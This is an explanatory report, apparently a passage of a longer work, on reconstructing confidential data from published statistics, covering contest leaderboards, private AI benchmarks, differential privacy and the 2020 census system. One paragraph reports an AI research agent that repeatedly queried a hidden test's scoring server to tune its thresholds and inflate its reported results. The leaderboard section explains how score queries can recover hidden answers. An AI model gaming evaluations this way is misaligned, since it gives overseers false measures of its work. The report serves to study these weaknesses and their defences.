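Adding noise to the score offers limited protection, because the participant can choose more extreme probabilities, which push the possible scores further apart until the noise can no longer hide the differences. In simulations, Aggarwal and colleagues still recovered every answer when the noise was about as large as the score, by using more submissions. Servers can make this harder by capping probabilities, as Kaggle did, which limits how much any one question can add to the score. Aggarwal and colleagues instead suggest changing some of the correct answers at random before computing the score.

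Some scores reveal much less. The AUC, another common measure, is the share of pairs of one "yes" case and one "no" case in which the participant gave the "yes" case a higher probability. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example with four questions in which only one set of answers fits an AUC of 0.75. But it also proves that for any given AUC strictly between 0 and 1, the number of sets that fit grows exponentially with the number of questions. In a large test, the AUC reveals individual answers only to a participant whose predictions are already nearly perfect. For example, with 45 "no" and 55 "yes" cases and an AUC of 0.985, the seven cases with the lowest probabilities must be "no" and the 17 with the highest must be "yes".

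### Random guesses and the Ladder

In an attack studied by Blum and Hardt, the participant uploads k lists of random answers, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each list kept agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages, though it doesn't establish any single answer for certain. The gain over guessing grows with √(k/n), where n is the number of questions. By a rough calculation, 400 random lists for 4,000 questions would raise the share of right answers from 50 to about 57 percent. The attack also tolerates errors in the score of up to 1/√n, or about 63 answers out of 4,000, whereas the subtraction method depends on a difference of a single answer.

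In a simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 answers counted toward the public score. The vote did much better than chance on those 4,000, so the public leaderboard result was misleadingly good. On the other 8,000, the vote was right only half the time.

Their defense, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the server repeats the old score. Over k submissions, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow as √k, while the Ladder's grows only as the cube root of log k. A version without a preset margin calculates one from the differences between the new submission and the participant's best earlier one. Correcting one of n answers raises the score by 1/n, which equals the margin, so the server repeats the old score. Correcting two answers at once does produce a new score, so this version blocks one-answer comparisons but can still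 leak information about the answers.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a participant with many accounts can get around the Ladder by making each submission from a new one, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take a million test cases. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a participant who adds features to a model one at a time and keeps those that make the published score jump. The features kept this way fit the public answers by pure chance. The Ladder doesn't prevent this because it publishes the actual score after each sufficient improvement.

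### Private benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Developers of AI systems face the same problem with private benchmarks, tests whose questions or answers they keep secret so that nobody can train a system on them. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Its contests from 2020 to 2024 all calculated interim scores from the same 100 private tasks, and participants received about 10,000 scores in total. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that participants could infer characteristics of the hidden tasks from how scores changed with their submissions, and that later gains might partly reflect adaptation to those 100 tasks.

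The warning describes a risk and includes no evidence that anybody recovered a task. A participant who can't see the questions also has a harder job than Whitehill, who had the images and needed only their categories. If a program solves one more hidden puzzle after a change, its author learns that the change helped somewhere, but not what the puzzle or its solution looked like.

The organizers announced their remedy in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) and adopted it in the next edition of the benchmark. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), interim scores now come from 120 "semi-private" tasks and final scores from another 120 that stay fully private. The organizers acknowledge that the semi-private tasks also carry some risk of leaking because they have been sent to commercial AI services to test those systems.

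AI agents that do research on their own have made it easier to send large numbers of queries. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, built on the model glm-5.2, that had to improve on published results for detecting network attacks. It wrote a script that sent candidate thresholds one at a time to the scoring server and kept those with the highest accuracy on the hidden test. The log shows 128 calls. This produced three thresholds that fit the hidden data unusually well, and the paper attributes much of the reported improvement to this tuning. The agent did not recover test answers, but a similar loop that changed one answer per call could have recovered more than a hundred on a server that accepts lists of answers and returns exact scores.

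*CapBencher*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that keeping a benchmark private does not stop participants from fitting their systems to it through repeated scoring. It proposes publishing benchmarks without fully disclosing the correct answers, in a way that would also make such fitting detectable. None of these recent papers reports that anyone has reconstructed the answers of a private AI benchmark from its scores. The demonstrated recoveries are still those of 2017 and 2021, which relied on log-loss, visible questions and a server that scored whatever participants submitted.

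### Who chooses the queries

The table compares the attacks by who decided which numbers to compute.

| Case | Who chose the queries | Numbers used | What the attacker learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffix, one range of loans | Attacker | 3,500 noisy counts | The status of all 73 loans |
| TableBuilder's algorithm, noise up to 2 | Attacker | About 400 noisy counts per value | All 107 exact counts |
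| Kaggle contest, 2017 | Attacker | 98 scores | All 512 answers |
| Pooled DNA | Publisher | Shares at many thousands of positions | Whether a known person was in the pool |
| Survival curve | Publisher | One curve, plus any counts printed with it | An approximate list of times and deaths |
| Mean and standard deviation of five ratings | Publisher | Two numbers | One to four possible sets of answers |

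Attackers who choose the queries can concentrate them on a small target. Cohen and Nissim used 48 queries per loan on a range of 73 loans and ignored the rest of the table. Whitehill needed only one score for about every five answers because he chose his probabilities so that each possible outcome would produce a different score. A reader of a finished publication can't choose which statistics it contains, and those statistics may not be enough to determine any confidential values.

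A fixed publication can still be unsafe, as the 2010 census tables show. But a publisher that chooses its own queries can at least try to reconstruct its data before the release. The operator of a query system cannot test every combination that users might try later. It can cap, restrict or withdraw the service once an attack becomes known, whereas a publisher cannot take back a table that people have already copied.

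A contest leaderboard involves both situations. The scores are public, but only someone who knows the guesses behind a score can use it to learn about the answers. The participant who submitted those guesses receives the score as the reply to a query they designed. Anyone else sees only how many answers were right, and most readers of an AI audit report are in the same position. Whitehill pointed out in 2015 that participants with accurate but different guesses could pool their lists and scores to work out more answers than any of them could alone.

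## Differential privacy and the system built for the 2020 census

Diffix and TableBuilder added about the same amount of noise to each answer no matter how many answers a user had collected, so attackers could cancel it out by asking more questions. Differential privacy sets the amount of noise based on the number of answers.

### The definition

Let M be a procedure that computes statistics from a confidential dataset and adds random noise before publishing them. Let x and x′ be two versions of the dataset that differ in one person's record. M satisfies differential privacy with a privacy-loss budget of ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

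P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E]

Changing one person's answers can raise or lower the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. The limit applies in both directions because either set of answers can be treated as the original. If ε is 0, people's answers have no effect on the probability of any result, so the statistics are useless.

Like the leave-one-out comparison, the definition of differential privacy concerns only what an attacker gains from a person's own record. It applies regardless of what the attacker already knows.

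### One noisy count

Suppose an agency wants to publish the number of Asian residents in a block. An attacker knows everyone's answer except one person's and can tell that the true count is 2 or 3. The agency adds a random whole number k to the true count, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|), and publishes the result, 3.

| | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing 3 if the true count is 3 | 24.5% | 90.5% |
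| Chance of publishing 3 if the true count is 2 | 14.9% | 4.5% |
| Ratio of the two chances | 1.65 | 20.1 |
| Attacker's confidence in 3, after starting at 50% | 62% | 95% |

The ratio is exactly e^ε in both columns. It would be the same if the agency had published 9, because a noise value of 6 is e^ε times as likely as a value of 7. With the smaller budget, the published count is off by about 2 on average, which is a large error for a count of 3 and a negligible one for a count of 30,000. With the larger budget, it is off by about 0.1.

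### How budgets add up

If the agency publishes two counts with independent noise, the attacker can multiply the two ratios. Their product is at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the budgets add, as the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) also explains. A hundred counts with a budget of 0.5 each would have a total budget of 50, which puts almost no limit on what the attacker can learn. To keep the total at 0.5, the agency would have to give each count a budget of 0.005, and the noise in each would have a standard deviation of about 283.

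A census is still possible because the cells of a table don't each need their own budget. Changing one record only moves a person from one cell of a table to another, which alters two counts whether the table has ten cells or ten million. An agency can therefore publish the population of every block in the country with the same budget as the population of two blocks. The total budget needed depends on how many tables include the same person.

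This accounting protects against the attacks described in the reconstruction theorems. With a total budget of 0.5, an attacker who starts at fifty-fifty about someone's secret bit can become at most 62 percent sure of it, no matter how many counts are published or how powerful the computer is. This means nobody could rebuild 95 percent of a list of coin tosses.

### The variant used in 2020

With the noise in the example, the ratio never exceeds e^ε. With noise from a bell curve, the ratio has no upper limit. If the standard deviation is 2, a published 3 is 1.13 times as likely when the true count is 3 as when it is 2. A published 10 is 6.5 times as likely, and a published 30 is almost 1,000 times as likely. But the agency would practically never publish 30 in either case, so a rule about the largest possible ratio is too strict for this kind of noise.

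Zero-concentrated differential privacy limits how the ratio is distributed instead of its maximum. Its budget is ρ (rho), and the condition is

D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα for every α > 1

where D_α is a kind of average of the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, that gives more weight to large ratios as α rises. With bell-curve noise, the logarithm of the ratio averages at most ρ and varies around that average with a standard deviation of at most √(2ρ).

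These budgets add too, but the noise grows more slowly with the number of counts. A count that changes by 1 when a record changes uses 1/(2σ²) of the budget, where σ is the standard deviation of its noise. For k such counts and a fixed total budget ρ, σ has to be √(k/(2ρ)), so a hundred times as many counts need only ten times the noise. With a ρ of 0.5, 10,000 counts about 10,000 people need noise with a standard deviation of 100. This is the square root of the number of people, the scale at which the reconstruction attacks stop working.

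*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Bureau switched to this variant during development because it gave more accurate results in tests. The system draws its noise from a version of the bell curve that produces only whole numbers. Bell-curve noise also has fewer extreme values, which reduces the worst errors in the finished tables.

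### Why the Bureau chose it

The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee decides how to protect published data. When it approved the 2010 tables, it acknowledged that "the problem of block population size and disclosure avoidance is real", as Abowd and Hawes (2022) recount in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*. The Bureau had used differential privacy since 2008 in OnTheMap, an online tool about where people live and work, and its staff began work on an algorithm for the 2020 census in 2016. In 2017 the committee saw the first results of the reconstruction experiment and concluded that swapping protected people far less than it had believed.

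Several properties of differential privacy influenced the choice. The Bureau can publish its program and all its settings and keep only the random numbers secret. With swapping, it had to hide the settings, so researchers could not work out how much error swapping had added to their results. No computation on the published figures can weaken the guarantee, because the definition covers every possible result. The Bureau can also add up the privacy budgets of everything it publishes from the same census before the individual records become public in 2092.

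Suppression comes closest to this kind of guarantee. With a single calculation covering all the tables, the Bureau can prove that nobody can recover the hidden cells by subtraction. But the proof fails if the Bureau processes two sets of tables separately, or if an attacker already knows one of the hidden cells. With differential privacy, the protection weakens gradually and by a known amount as more tables appear. This is a reason to use differential privacy's accounting, but it doesn't show that any particular privacy budget is small enough.

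By April 2019 the Bureau had used an early version on data from a trial census. In October 2019 it published 2010 census tables processed with the new method, so users could compare them with the original tables.

### Noisy counts at six levels

The program, called the TopDown algorithm, classifies people in the redistricting data by voting age, Hispanic origin, 63 race answers and eight types of residence, such as household, prison or student housing, which makes 2,016 types of person. There were 5,892,698 blocks where someone might live. The full list has one count for each type of person in each block, or 11.9 billion counts, about 36 for every resident, and almost all of them are zero.

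The simplest method, adding noise to the block counts and summing them for larger areas, would also add up the noise. In an example by Abowd and colleagues, a ρ of ½ allows noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every block's population, which gives the national total a standard deviation of about 2,400. If the Bureau instead divides the same budget equally among six geographic levels and counts each level separately, the standard deviation is only about 2.4 at every level, including the nation.

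TopDown therefore takes new noisy counts for the nation and for each state, county, tract, block group (a cluster of neighboring blocks) and block. At each level it measures the total population, several smaller tables, such as race by Hispanic origin, and all 2,016 detailed counts. The table shows how the Bureau split the budget for persons. The last two columns follow from the published settings, because a table of counts uses a budget of 1/σ² when changing one record alters two of its cells.

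| Level | Share of the persons budget (%) | Noise in total population (standard deviation) | Noise in each detailed count (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5 | None, published exactly | 4.4 |
| State | 35.1 | None, published exactly | 4.5 |
| County | 10.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Tract | 16.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Block group | 30.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Block | 4.0 | 89 | 3.2 |

The states' share is large because tribal lands often cross county lines and would otherwise have inaccurate figures. In states with such lands, TopDown uses most of the state-level budget for separate population counts of the tribal areas and the rest of the state. It also regroups blocks internally so that towns and other local areas can be assembled from fewer pieces. As a result, its block groups differ from the official ones.

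A block's population total has so much noise that it is of little use on its own. In the trial settings of April 2021, blocks received half of the persons budget. The Bureau then moved most of that half to block groups and tracts. The blocks' share fell from a ρ of about 0.53 to about 0.10, even though the total budget more than doubled.

### Figures without noise

TopDown leaves some figures exact. The Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) lists them as the population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters in each block.

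The state totals are exact because House seats depend on them. The other two exact counts are of buildings rather than people, and the Bureau already gives local governments counts of addresses by block so that they can check its address list. The Bureau does add noise to the number of people living in those buildings. In 2010, swapping left each block's total and adult populations unchanged.

Publishing a figure exactly in effect uses an infinite privacy-loss budget, so the Bureau leaves exact figures out of its accounting. The privacy guarantee covers everything else, and Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that the exact figures make the guarantee harder to interpret.

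### Turning noisy counts into a census

Some of the noisy counts are negative, and the tracts in a county don't add up to the noisy figure for the county. The Bureau asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, to study how to deal with these inconsistencies. The Bureau's table-making software also takes a file with one record per person, which can't represent a negative count.

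TopDown solves this one geographic level at a time, starting with the nation. It finds non-negative counts that are as close as possible to the noisy ones, giving more weight to the more precise measurements, and a second step rounds the results to whole numbers. It then fixes the national counts and does the same for the states, whose counts must sum to the national ones. It continues in this way through counties, tracts and block groups to blocks. The result is a whole number of people of each type in each block, which the program writes to a file with one record per person. Every published table comes from that file, so all the tables agree.

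For example, suppose a block has 40 residents, all of one type, and four other types have a true count of zero. The noisy counts are 41 for the first type and 3, −2, 1 and −4 for the others. If the block's total is already fixed at 40, the closest non-negative counts that add up to 40 are 39, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The adjustment has moved one resident into a type that nobody in the block belongs to.

With enough repetitions, the errors in the noisy counts would average out to zero, but the errors in the adjusted counts would not. A true zero can only stay the same or go up, and because the total is fixed, the larger counts have to go down to compensate. Each area has thousands of zeros, so these small errors can add up. To limit them, the final version sets an area's total population before dividing it among types, at every level between the nation and the blocks.

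### How the budget grew

The Bureau raised the budget several times in response to complaints about accuracy. The four demonstration products released before April 2021 used an ε of 4.0 for persons, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The April 2021 version used 10.3, after staff did more than 600 test runs to find the smallest budget that met an accuracy target for drawing districts. The target required that, in at least 95 percent of areas with 500 or more people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population be within five percentage points of its true value.

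Users then asked for more accurate figures for towns, tribal areas, and race and ethnicity. The committee met for four and a half hours in total in early June 2021 and settled on an ε of 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing units, or 19.61 together. The Census Bureau (2021) confirmed these values in a press release and said it could not satisfy users who wanted nearly perfect block data without undermining the privacy protection.

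The Bureau set the budgets in ρ, at 2.56 for persons and 0.07 for housing units, and converted them to ε so that people could compare them with other uses of differential privacy. The converted guarantees can fail with a probability of at most one in ten billion. Adding the two values of ε overstates the total, since adding the two values of ρ and then converting gives a smaller number.

In October 2022 the committee approved the settings for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics file, which replaced the 2010 tables that the reconstruction experiment had used. The file includes detailed ages and household information. The Bureau again looked for a small privacy-loss budget that would meet accuracy targets. Because the file describes the same people as the redistricting data, its budget adds to the redistricting data's 19.61.

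### What a budget of 17 guarantees

With an ε of 17.14, the definition allows a published result to be up to 28 million times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. In principle, an attacker who thought a claim about the person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become more than 96 percent sure of it. The limit on this ratio was about 55 for the early demonstration data and about 30,000 in April 2021. The National Academies report says the protection achieved with such high values of ε is "harder to know". *Census TopDown* (2022), a study by outside researchers who built a simpler version of the algorithm, describes its overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood".

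The objection is correct about ε, but the ratio almost never gets as large as ε allows. With bell-curve noise, a ρ of 2.56 means the logarithm of the ratio averages 2.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 13. The logarithm exceeds 17.14 less than once in ten billion cases. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single value of ε gives a very incomplete picture of the protection.

A better measure is how often an attacker could guess a person's record correctly. Suppose the attacker knows every other record in the country, considers two possible records for the target equally likely, and uses all the noisy counts. The best guess is then correct with probability Φ(√(ρ/2)), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. For a ρ of 2.56 this is 87 percent, if the two records differ in everything the Bureau counted, including the state.

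The limit on the attacker's accuracy is lower when only one fact is in doubt. If that fact is the target's race, the counts of total population or voting age don't help. About 39 percent of the persons budget, a ρ of about 1.0, went to counts that involve race, so the attacker would be right at most 76 percent of the time. If the attacker knows everything except which of two blocks in the same block group the target lives in, the limit is about 59 percent.

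These are rough calculations for the redistricting data alone. They leave out the figures published exactly, and the demographic file would raise all of the results. They are also averages, and in the example about race, the noise would leave the attacker more than 99 percent sure of the right answer for about six people in a thousand. Still, they suggest that the guarantee is much stronger than a factor of 28 million implies, though much weaker than the one given by the epsilon values below 1 used in textbook examples.

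The Bureau's own reply rests on a test from Abowd and colleagues' study of the 2010 tables. They processed the 2010 census with the 2020 system, using the settings for the demographic file, and repeated their attack on the output. For people unlike their neighbors, the attack did about as well as guessing in proportion to the block's published counts.

This shows that the new system defeats the attack that had defeated swapping, but the paper limits its claim to attacks "as we have modeled them here". The solver looks for records that fit the published tables exactly, which makes sense for exact tables. When the tables come from TopDown, the best it can do is rebuild the file of altered records from which the Bureau made them. The test did not include a more capable attacker, who could use the published noise settings to work out which original records were most likely. Results from one attack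 give a lower bound on the risk, and the proof gives an upper bound. With a privacy budget this large, the two bounds are far apart.

### Errors from the noise and from the adjustment

Nearly all the error in counties' total populations comes from the noise. A standard deviation of 2.2 implies an average absolute error of about 1.7 people, and the average in a test on 2010 data was 1.75. Researchers can easily account for this noise because it has no tendency up or down and its size is public.

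The noisy total for a block has a standard deviation of 89, but after the adjustment the published figure is off by only about five people on average. The adjustment reduces the error by requiring that counts not be negative and that the blocks add up to the much more precise figure for their block group. However, it also means that errors no longer average out, because blocks with few or no people tend to gain residents and crowded blocks tend to lose them. The title of a Full Stack Economics article, *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house*, describes an extreme case. Among block groups, the most racially mixed tend to lose people and the most uniform tend to gain them.

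TopDown also introduces error by processing people and housing units separately, so dividing a small area's household population by its number of occupied homes may give an impossible household size.

Some researchers asked the Bureau to publish the noisy counts from before the adjustment. Releasing them uses no additional privacy budget, because the accounting already covers them. Suppose a researcher adds up the populations of 10,000 scattered blocks with 100 to 999 residents each. In the Bureau's test, the adjusted counts for such blocks had a median error of −5. If every block were five people short, the total would be 50,000 short. With the noisy counts, the errors partly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of about 8,900, which the researcher can report as its uncertainty.

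For a single block, the same noisy total would be much less accurate than the adjusted one. Anyone who uses the noisy counts also has to deal with negative numbers and tables that disagree. Statistical methods can combine all the noisy counts into estimates with valid margins of error, and Abowd and colleagues call the early results promising. But the calculations are demanding, and the 2020 census has billions of counts.

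## Tests of swapping, suppression, coarsening and noise against each other

Adding noise makes census figures less accurate, so the case for it depends on whether older methods could have protected people with less damage to the statistics. Abowd and colleagues tested this by protecting the original 2010 responses in several ways, making the same tables from each version and running the same attack on them. They also counted how many tables the suppression rules of the 1980 census would have withheld. They did not test heavier coarsening, the method the Department of Commerce now prefers.

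### One attack on four versions of the census

Besides the 2010 rules and the 2020 system, the team tested swapping 5 percent and 50 percent of all homes, the lowest and highest rates in more than 40 experiments. In the table, the "most exposed" are the 3,364,000 people from the earlier test who are unlike their neighbors and are the only ones in their block of their sex and age group.

| Protection | All people: rebuilt records that match the original (%) | Most exposed: precision, commercial data (%) | Most exposed: precision, ideal file (%) | Most exposed: correct answers, ideal file |
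|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 rules | 91.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 2,301,000 |
| 5% of homes swapped | 91.1 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 3,111,000 |
| 50% of homes swapped | 62.6 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 1,568,000 |
| 2020 system | 36.6 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 147,000 |
| Proportional guess | – | 20.9 | 20.2 | 488,000 |

Swapping 5 percent of homes at random protected people less than the Bureau's 2010 rules, which targeted households that stood out. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 94.9 percent of the rebuilt records matched the original after the random swap, compared with 74.0 percent under the 2010 rules. The comparison shows that targeting helps, but not how well targeted swapping would have worked at a higher rate.

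When random swapping moves half of all homes, about half of the exposed people stay where they were, and an attacker can find their records as easily as before. The attack was right about 47 percent of the exposed people. Swapping therefore protects people roughly in proportion to the share of homes it moves, and the Bureau would have had to move almost everyone to make the attack no better than guessing.

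The 2020 system mostly prevented the attacker from finding a record. The rebuilt file contained someone of the right sex and age group in the right block for only 671,000 of the exposed people, and the race and ethnicity on those records were right about as often as a guess would be. The attacker needs a block's counts of men and women by age to locate anyone, and the noise changes the published counts.

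In small places, this protection works by making the rebuilt records inaccurate. Under the 2020 system, 8.0 percent of rebuilt records match the original responses in blocks with fewer than ten people, compared with 76.0 percent in blocks with 1,000 or more residents.

### What heavy swapping costs

Abowd and colleagues found that the 5 percent swap was about as accurate as the published 2010 tables. The 50 percent swap was far less accurate than the 2020 system on most statistics, although more of the records rebuilt from it matched the originals.

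The likely reason is that a match requires the right block, while most users of census data add blocks together. The 2020 system measures counties and tracts separately, so their figures stay accurate even when many block records are wrong. The 50 percent swap moved homes long distances. The program gave each home a working tract, which was its true tract for 30 percent of homes, a random tract in the same county for 40 percent, and a random tract in the same state for the rest. It then looked for partners with the same working tract. In only about 9 percent of pairs would both homes' working tracts be their true ones, and about half of all pairs would include a home that could come from anywhere in the state. The program also let some homes swap with homes that had one or two more residents, so even population totals changed.

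Swapping half of all homes, but only within their own tracts, would leave each tract's figures exact. It would probably protect about as many of the exposed people, because half of them would still move to another block. Abowd and colleagues do not discuss such a run, so their conclusion applies less firmly to heavy swapping in general than to the settings they chose.

Abowd and Hawes conclude that a swapping program aimed at vulnerable households would need a much higher swap rate than in 2010, because more than half of the population are unique in their block. Such a program would still not need to move everyone.

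Swapping also distorts figures most for places that differ from the rest of the country. Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, proved that the expected error is larger for groups whose racial makeup differs more from that of the whole population. Suppose 60 percent of a town's residents are Black, in a state where 10 percent are, and an agency swaps the records of a tenth of the town's homes with those of random homes elsewhere in the state. The town's published share falls to about 55 percent. In a town where 12 percent of residents are Black, it would fall only to 11.8 percent.

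Christ and colleagues also simulated a linkage attack on a demographic dataset and counted the people it identified. In their tests, swapping and differential privacy produced about equally useful data for minority groups. Swapping strong enough to protect people adequately was no more accurate than differential privacy and often much less so, according to a summary by Columbia Engineering, the school where Christ and Bellovin worked. Members of minorities also faced a higher risk of identification in the swapped data, because they are more often unique where they live. For the same reason, a program that favors unique households for swapping distorts their figures most.

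### Why hiding one cell is not enough

Suppression does not change any number that it leaves in print. In this invented table, an agency wants to hide the single resident of block B aged 18 to 64:

| | Under 18 | 18–64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Block B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Block C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 15 | 40 |

Blanking out the 1 does not protect it, because it can be recovered from block B's total (10 − 4 − 5 = 1). Hiding the 4 as well blocks this subtraction, but the column for ages 18 to 64 still reveals the 1 (10 − 3 − 6 = 1). Any row or column that contains a hidden cell must contain at least two, so protecting one cell takes at least four blanks, arranged in a rectangle.

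Suppose the agency hides the 5, 3, 4 and 1. Let d be the number of residents of block B aged 18 to 64. The printed numbers then show that block A has 4 − d people of that age, block B has 5 − d children and block A has 4 + d children. None of these counts can be negative, so d can be anything from 0 to 4:

| Hidden cell | Possible values | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block B, 18–64 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
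| Block A, 18–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Block B, under 18 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Block A, under 18 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Each column is a complete solution, and a reader cannot tell which of the five is true. The agency could create more uncertainty by hiding larger numbers. If it hid the 1, 5, 6 and 8 at the lower right, d could be anything from 0 to 6, but the blanks would cover 20 people instead of 13. For economic data, agencies use computer programs to choose blanks that protect every sensitive cell and remove as little else as possible.

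If another table shows any one of the four hidden numbers, a reader can calculate the other three. The 2010 census published the same counts in many overlapping tables, and the block counts in a tract add up to the tract's totals. The agency would therefore have to hide matching cells in other tables and other blocks, and then hide more cells to protect those. Abowd and Hawes expected this to leave most census data available only for large areas, but they didn't run a suppression program on the census to test it.

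### The 1980 rules applied to 2010

The team did run a simpler version based on the Bureau's 1980 rules, which have no complementary suppression. They merged the 63 race answers into seven groups because otherwise nearly every table would have failed. In the two redistricting tables that cover all ages, they replaced counts of 1 or 2 with 0. They withheld the two tables about adults wherever any group in the table had between 1 and 14 members.

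The rules would have withheld 87.7 percent of the block tables that count adults by race and Hispanic origin, 99.7 percent of the tract tables and almost every block group table. A block where all 30 adults are White and non-Hispanic passes because its other groups are empty, but a tract of several thousand people nearly always contains some group with fewer than 15 adults. The rules would have withheld 84.2 percent of the county tables, and only the state and national levels would have kept all their tables. The rules would also have withheld most other tables about persons for the 38.7 percent of inhabited blocks that have fewer than 15 residents.

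Abowd and colleagues also write that the rules would have changed as many as 83.8 percent of cells to zero. That figure seems to be a mistake, because it uses the same numbers as their count of withheld tables on the race of adults, 5,204,047 out of 6,206,505. In the block tables where the rules changed individual cells, they changed at most 8.1 percent of cells.

Withholding the tables would have made it impossible to draw legislative districts, because mapmakers need figures for every block when nobody yet knows where the new boundaries will run. Even with these losses, the suppression rules offer no provable defense. If a block's published total is 40 but its published groups add up to 39, a reader knows that someone is missing and can search other tables for that person.

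Suppression has also done badly outside the decennial census. The Opportunity Atlas is a public dataset on how children from each neighborhood fare as adults. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* notes that the Atlas's developers found that methods inspired by differential privacy performed significantly better than suppression.

### How coarsening protects people

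Coarsening means publishing fewer or vaguer numbers. In the equations A x = c for a block, merging two age groups replaces two equations with their sum, and merging ten blocks replaces ten sets of equations with one. The 2010 redistricting tables had 252 detailed cells for each block (two age groups by 126 combinations of race and Hispanic origin). That is about five cells per resident in a 50-person block. Using only seven race groups reduces the 252 cells to 28. If the agency also merges blocks into areas of 500 people, it publishes about one number for every 18 residents, and far more sets of records fit the tables.

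Larger areas also make people harder to single out. Suppose there are 60 equally common combinations of sex and age group. In a block of ten people, a resident has an 86 percent chance of being the only one with their combination. In an area of 50 the chance is 44 percent, and in an area of 250 it is under 2 percent. In an area that large, an attacker who knows someone's address, sex and age finds several possible records with different answers on race.

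Mild coarsening doesn't stop people from being identified. The age groups in the 2010 block tables hid adults' exact ages fairly well but were still narrow enough to find people. The attack without the 16 sets of tract tables comes closest to a direct test, because an agency could have left those tables out. Leaving them out lowered precision for the most exposed people only from 95.2 to 92.5 percent with the ideal file.

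Large areas can also reveal small ones if their boundaries cross. If an agency publishes figures for a district of 5,000 people and for a town that covers all of the district except one house, subtracting one set from the other gives the figures for that house. Merging small areas prevents this only if every published area is made from the same large pieces, which is difficult for towns, school districts and voting districts that share few boundaries.

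### Rounding

Rounding is a form of coarsening that keeps small areas in the tables. Raab's *It does what it says on the tin* (2026) proposes replacing every count from 0 to 9 with 10, every count from 10 to 19 with 20, and so on. In the earlier example of a block with one child, the tables showed 12 Asian residents and 11 Asian adults. Both numbers become 20, so subtracting one from the other no longer reveals the child's race.

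The method fails when a boundary separates the two counts. If the block had 20 Asian residents and 19 Asian adults, the tables would show 30 and 20, and anyone who knew there was only one child would know that the child is Asian. This happens about one time in ten when two groups differ by one person. Noise that an outsider cannot predict would leave doubt in every case.

An attacker can also combine many rounded tables to recover accurate information. Subtracting 5 from every rounded number gives a value within 5 of the truth, and the reconstruction theorems apply to errors of any kind. With errors that small, an attacker could correctly recover at least 90% of the secret bits from about 8,000 specially designed counts covering 4,000 people. Real census tables are much less varied, and an error of 5 is large in a block of 50.

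Raab tried the method on 51,064 heads of household in Edinburgh from the 1901 census of Scotland, using the rounded tables to generate artificial records. She did not attack the tables, and writes that the risk of publishing them needs further work. Her rule works badly for small areas. Applied to all 126 combinations of race and Hispanic origin in that 40-person block, it would put 10 in each of the 124 empty cells, bringing the table's total to 1,290 people. Raab corrects such totals afterward by subtracting a small amount from every cell, but her example covers a whole city rather than single blocks.

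### What coarsening costs small places

The higher the minimum population an agency sets for each area, the more detail it loses. If the Bureau applied its 2010 microdata rule, which required at least 100,000 people in every area, it could publish figures for at most about 3,000 areas instead of 6.2 million inhabited blocks. A county of 20,000 would have no figures of its own. A minimum of 1,000 would allow about 300,000 areas, but a village of 300 would still be combined with its neighbors. Carolina Demography (2026), a university research group, points out that agencies turned to noise so that they could publish more about small places and small populations.

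Abowd, who led the reconstruction experiment, told NPR that coarsening "is guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). He expects most political mapmakers to find the resulting data unusable. He also helped design the system that the order replaces, but the test of the 1980 rules supports his view that it is hard to serve mapmakers without block data.

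According to Mather's *What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* (2026), agencies mostly used coarsening alongside other methods until 2026, rather than as the main defense. The *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, an online tool from the research organization Population Reference Bureau (PRB), compares six methods on an invented table of young children. Its privacy and usefulness ratings are illustrative and not based on attacks. In August 2026 the Census Bureau announced that it planned to release demonstration data in mid-2027, but it gave no test results.

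The results will matter legally. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that the Bureau's acting director told an August 2026 panel that Title 13 still forbids publications that allow reidentification through reconstruction. The Bureau will judge the risk case by case, so each coarsened product could face the reidentification test that the 2010 tables failed.

### Who tested what

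The Bureau designed both the attack and the defense that came out best. Five of the 14 people who wrote the report on the attack had also written the paper on the TopDown algorithm. The Bureau had spent years adjusting that algorithm for accuracy, but the comparison set it against swapping without targeting and suppression without complementary suppression. The attack also looks for records that fit the tables exactly, so it is better suited to exact tables than to noisy ones.

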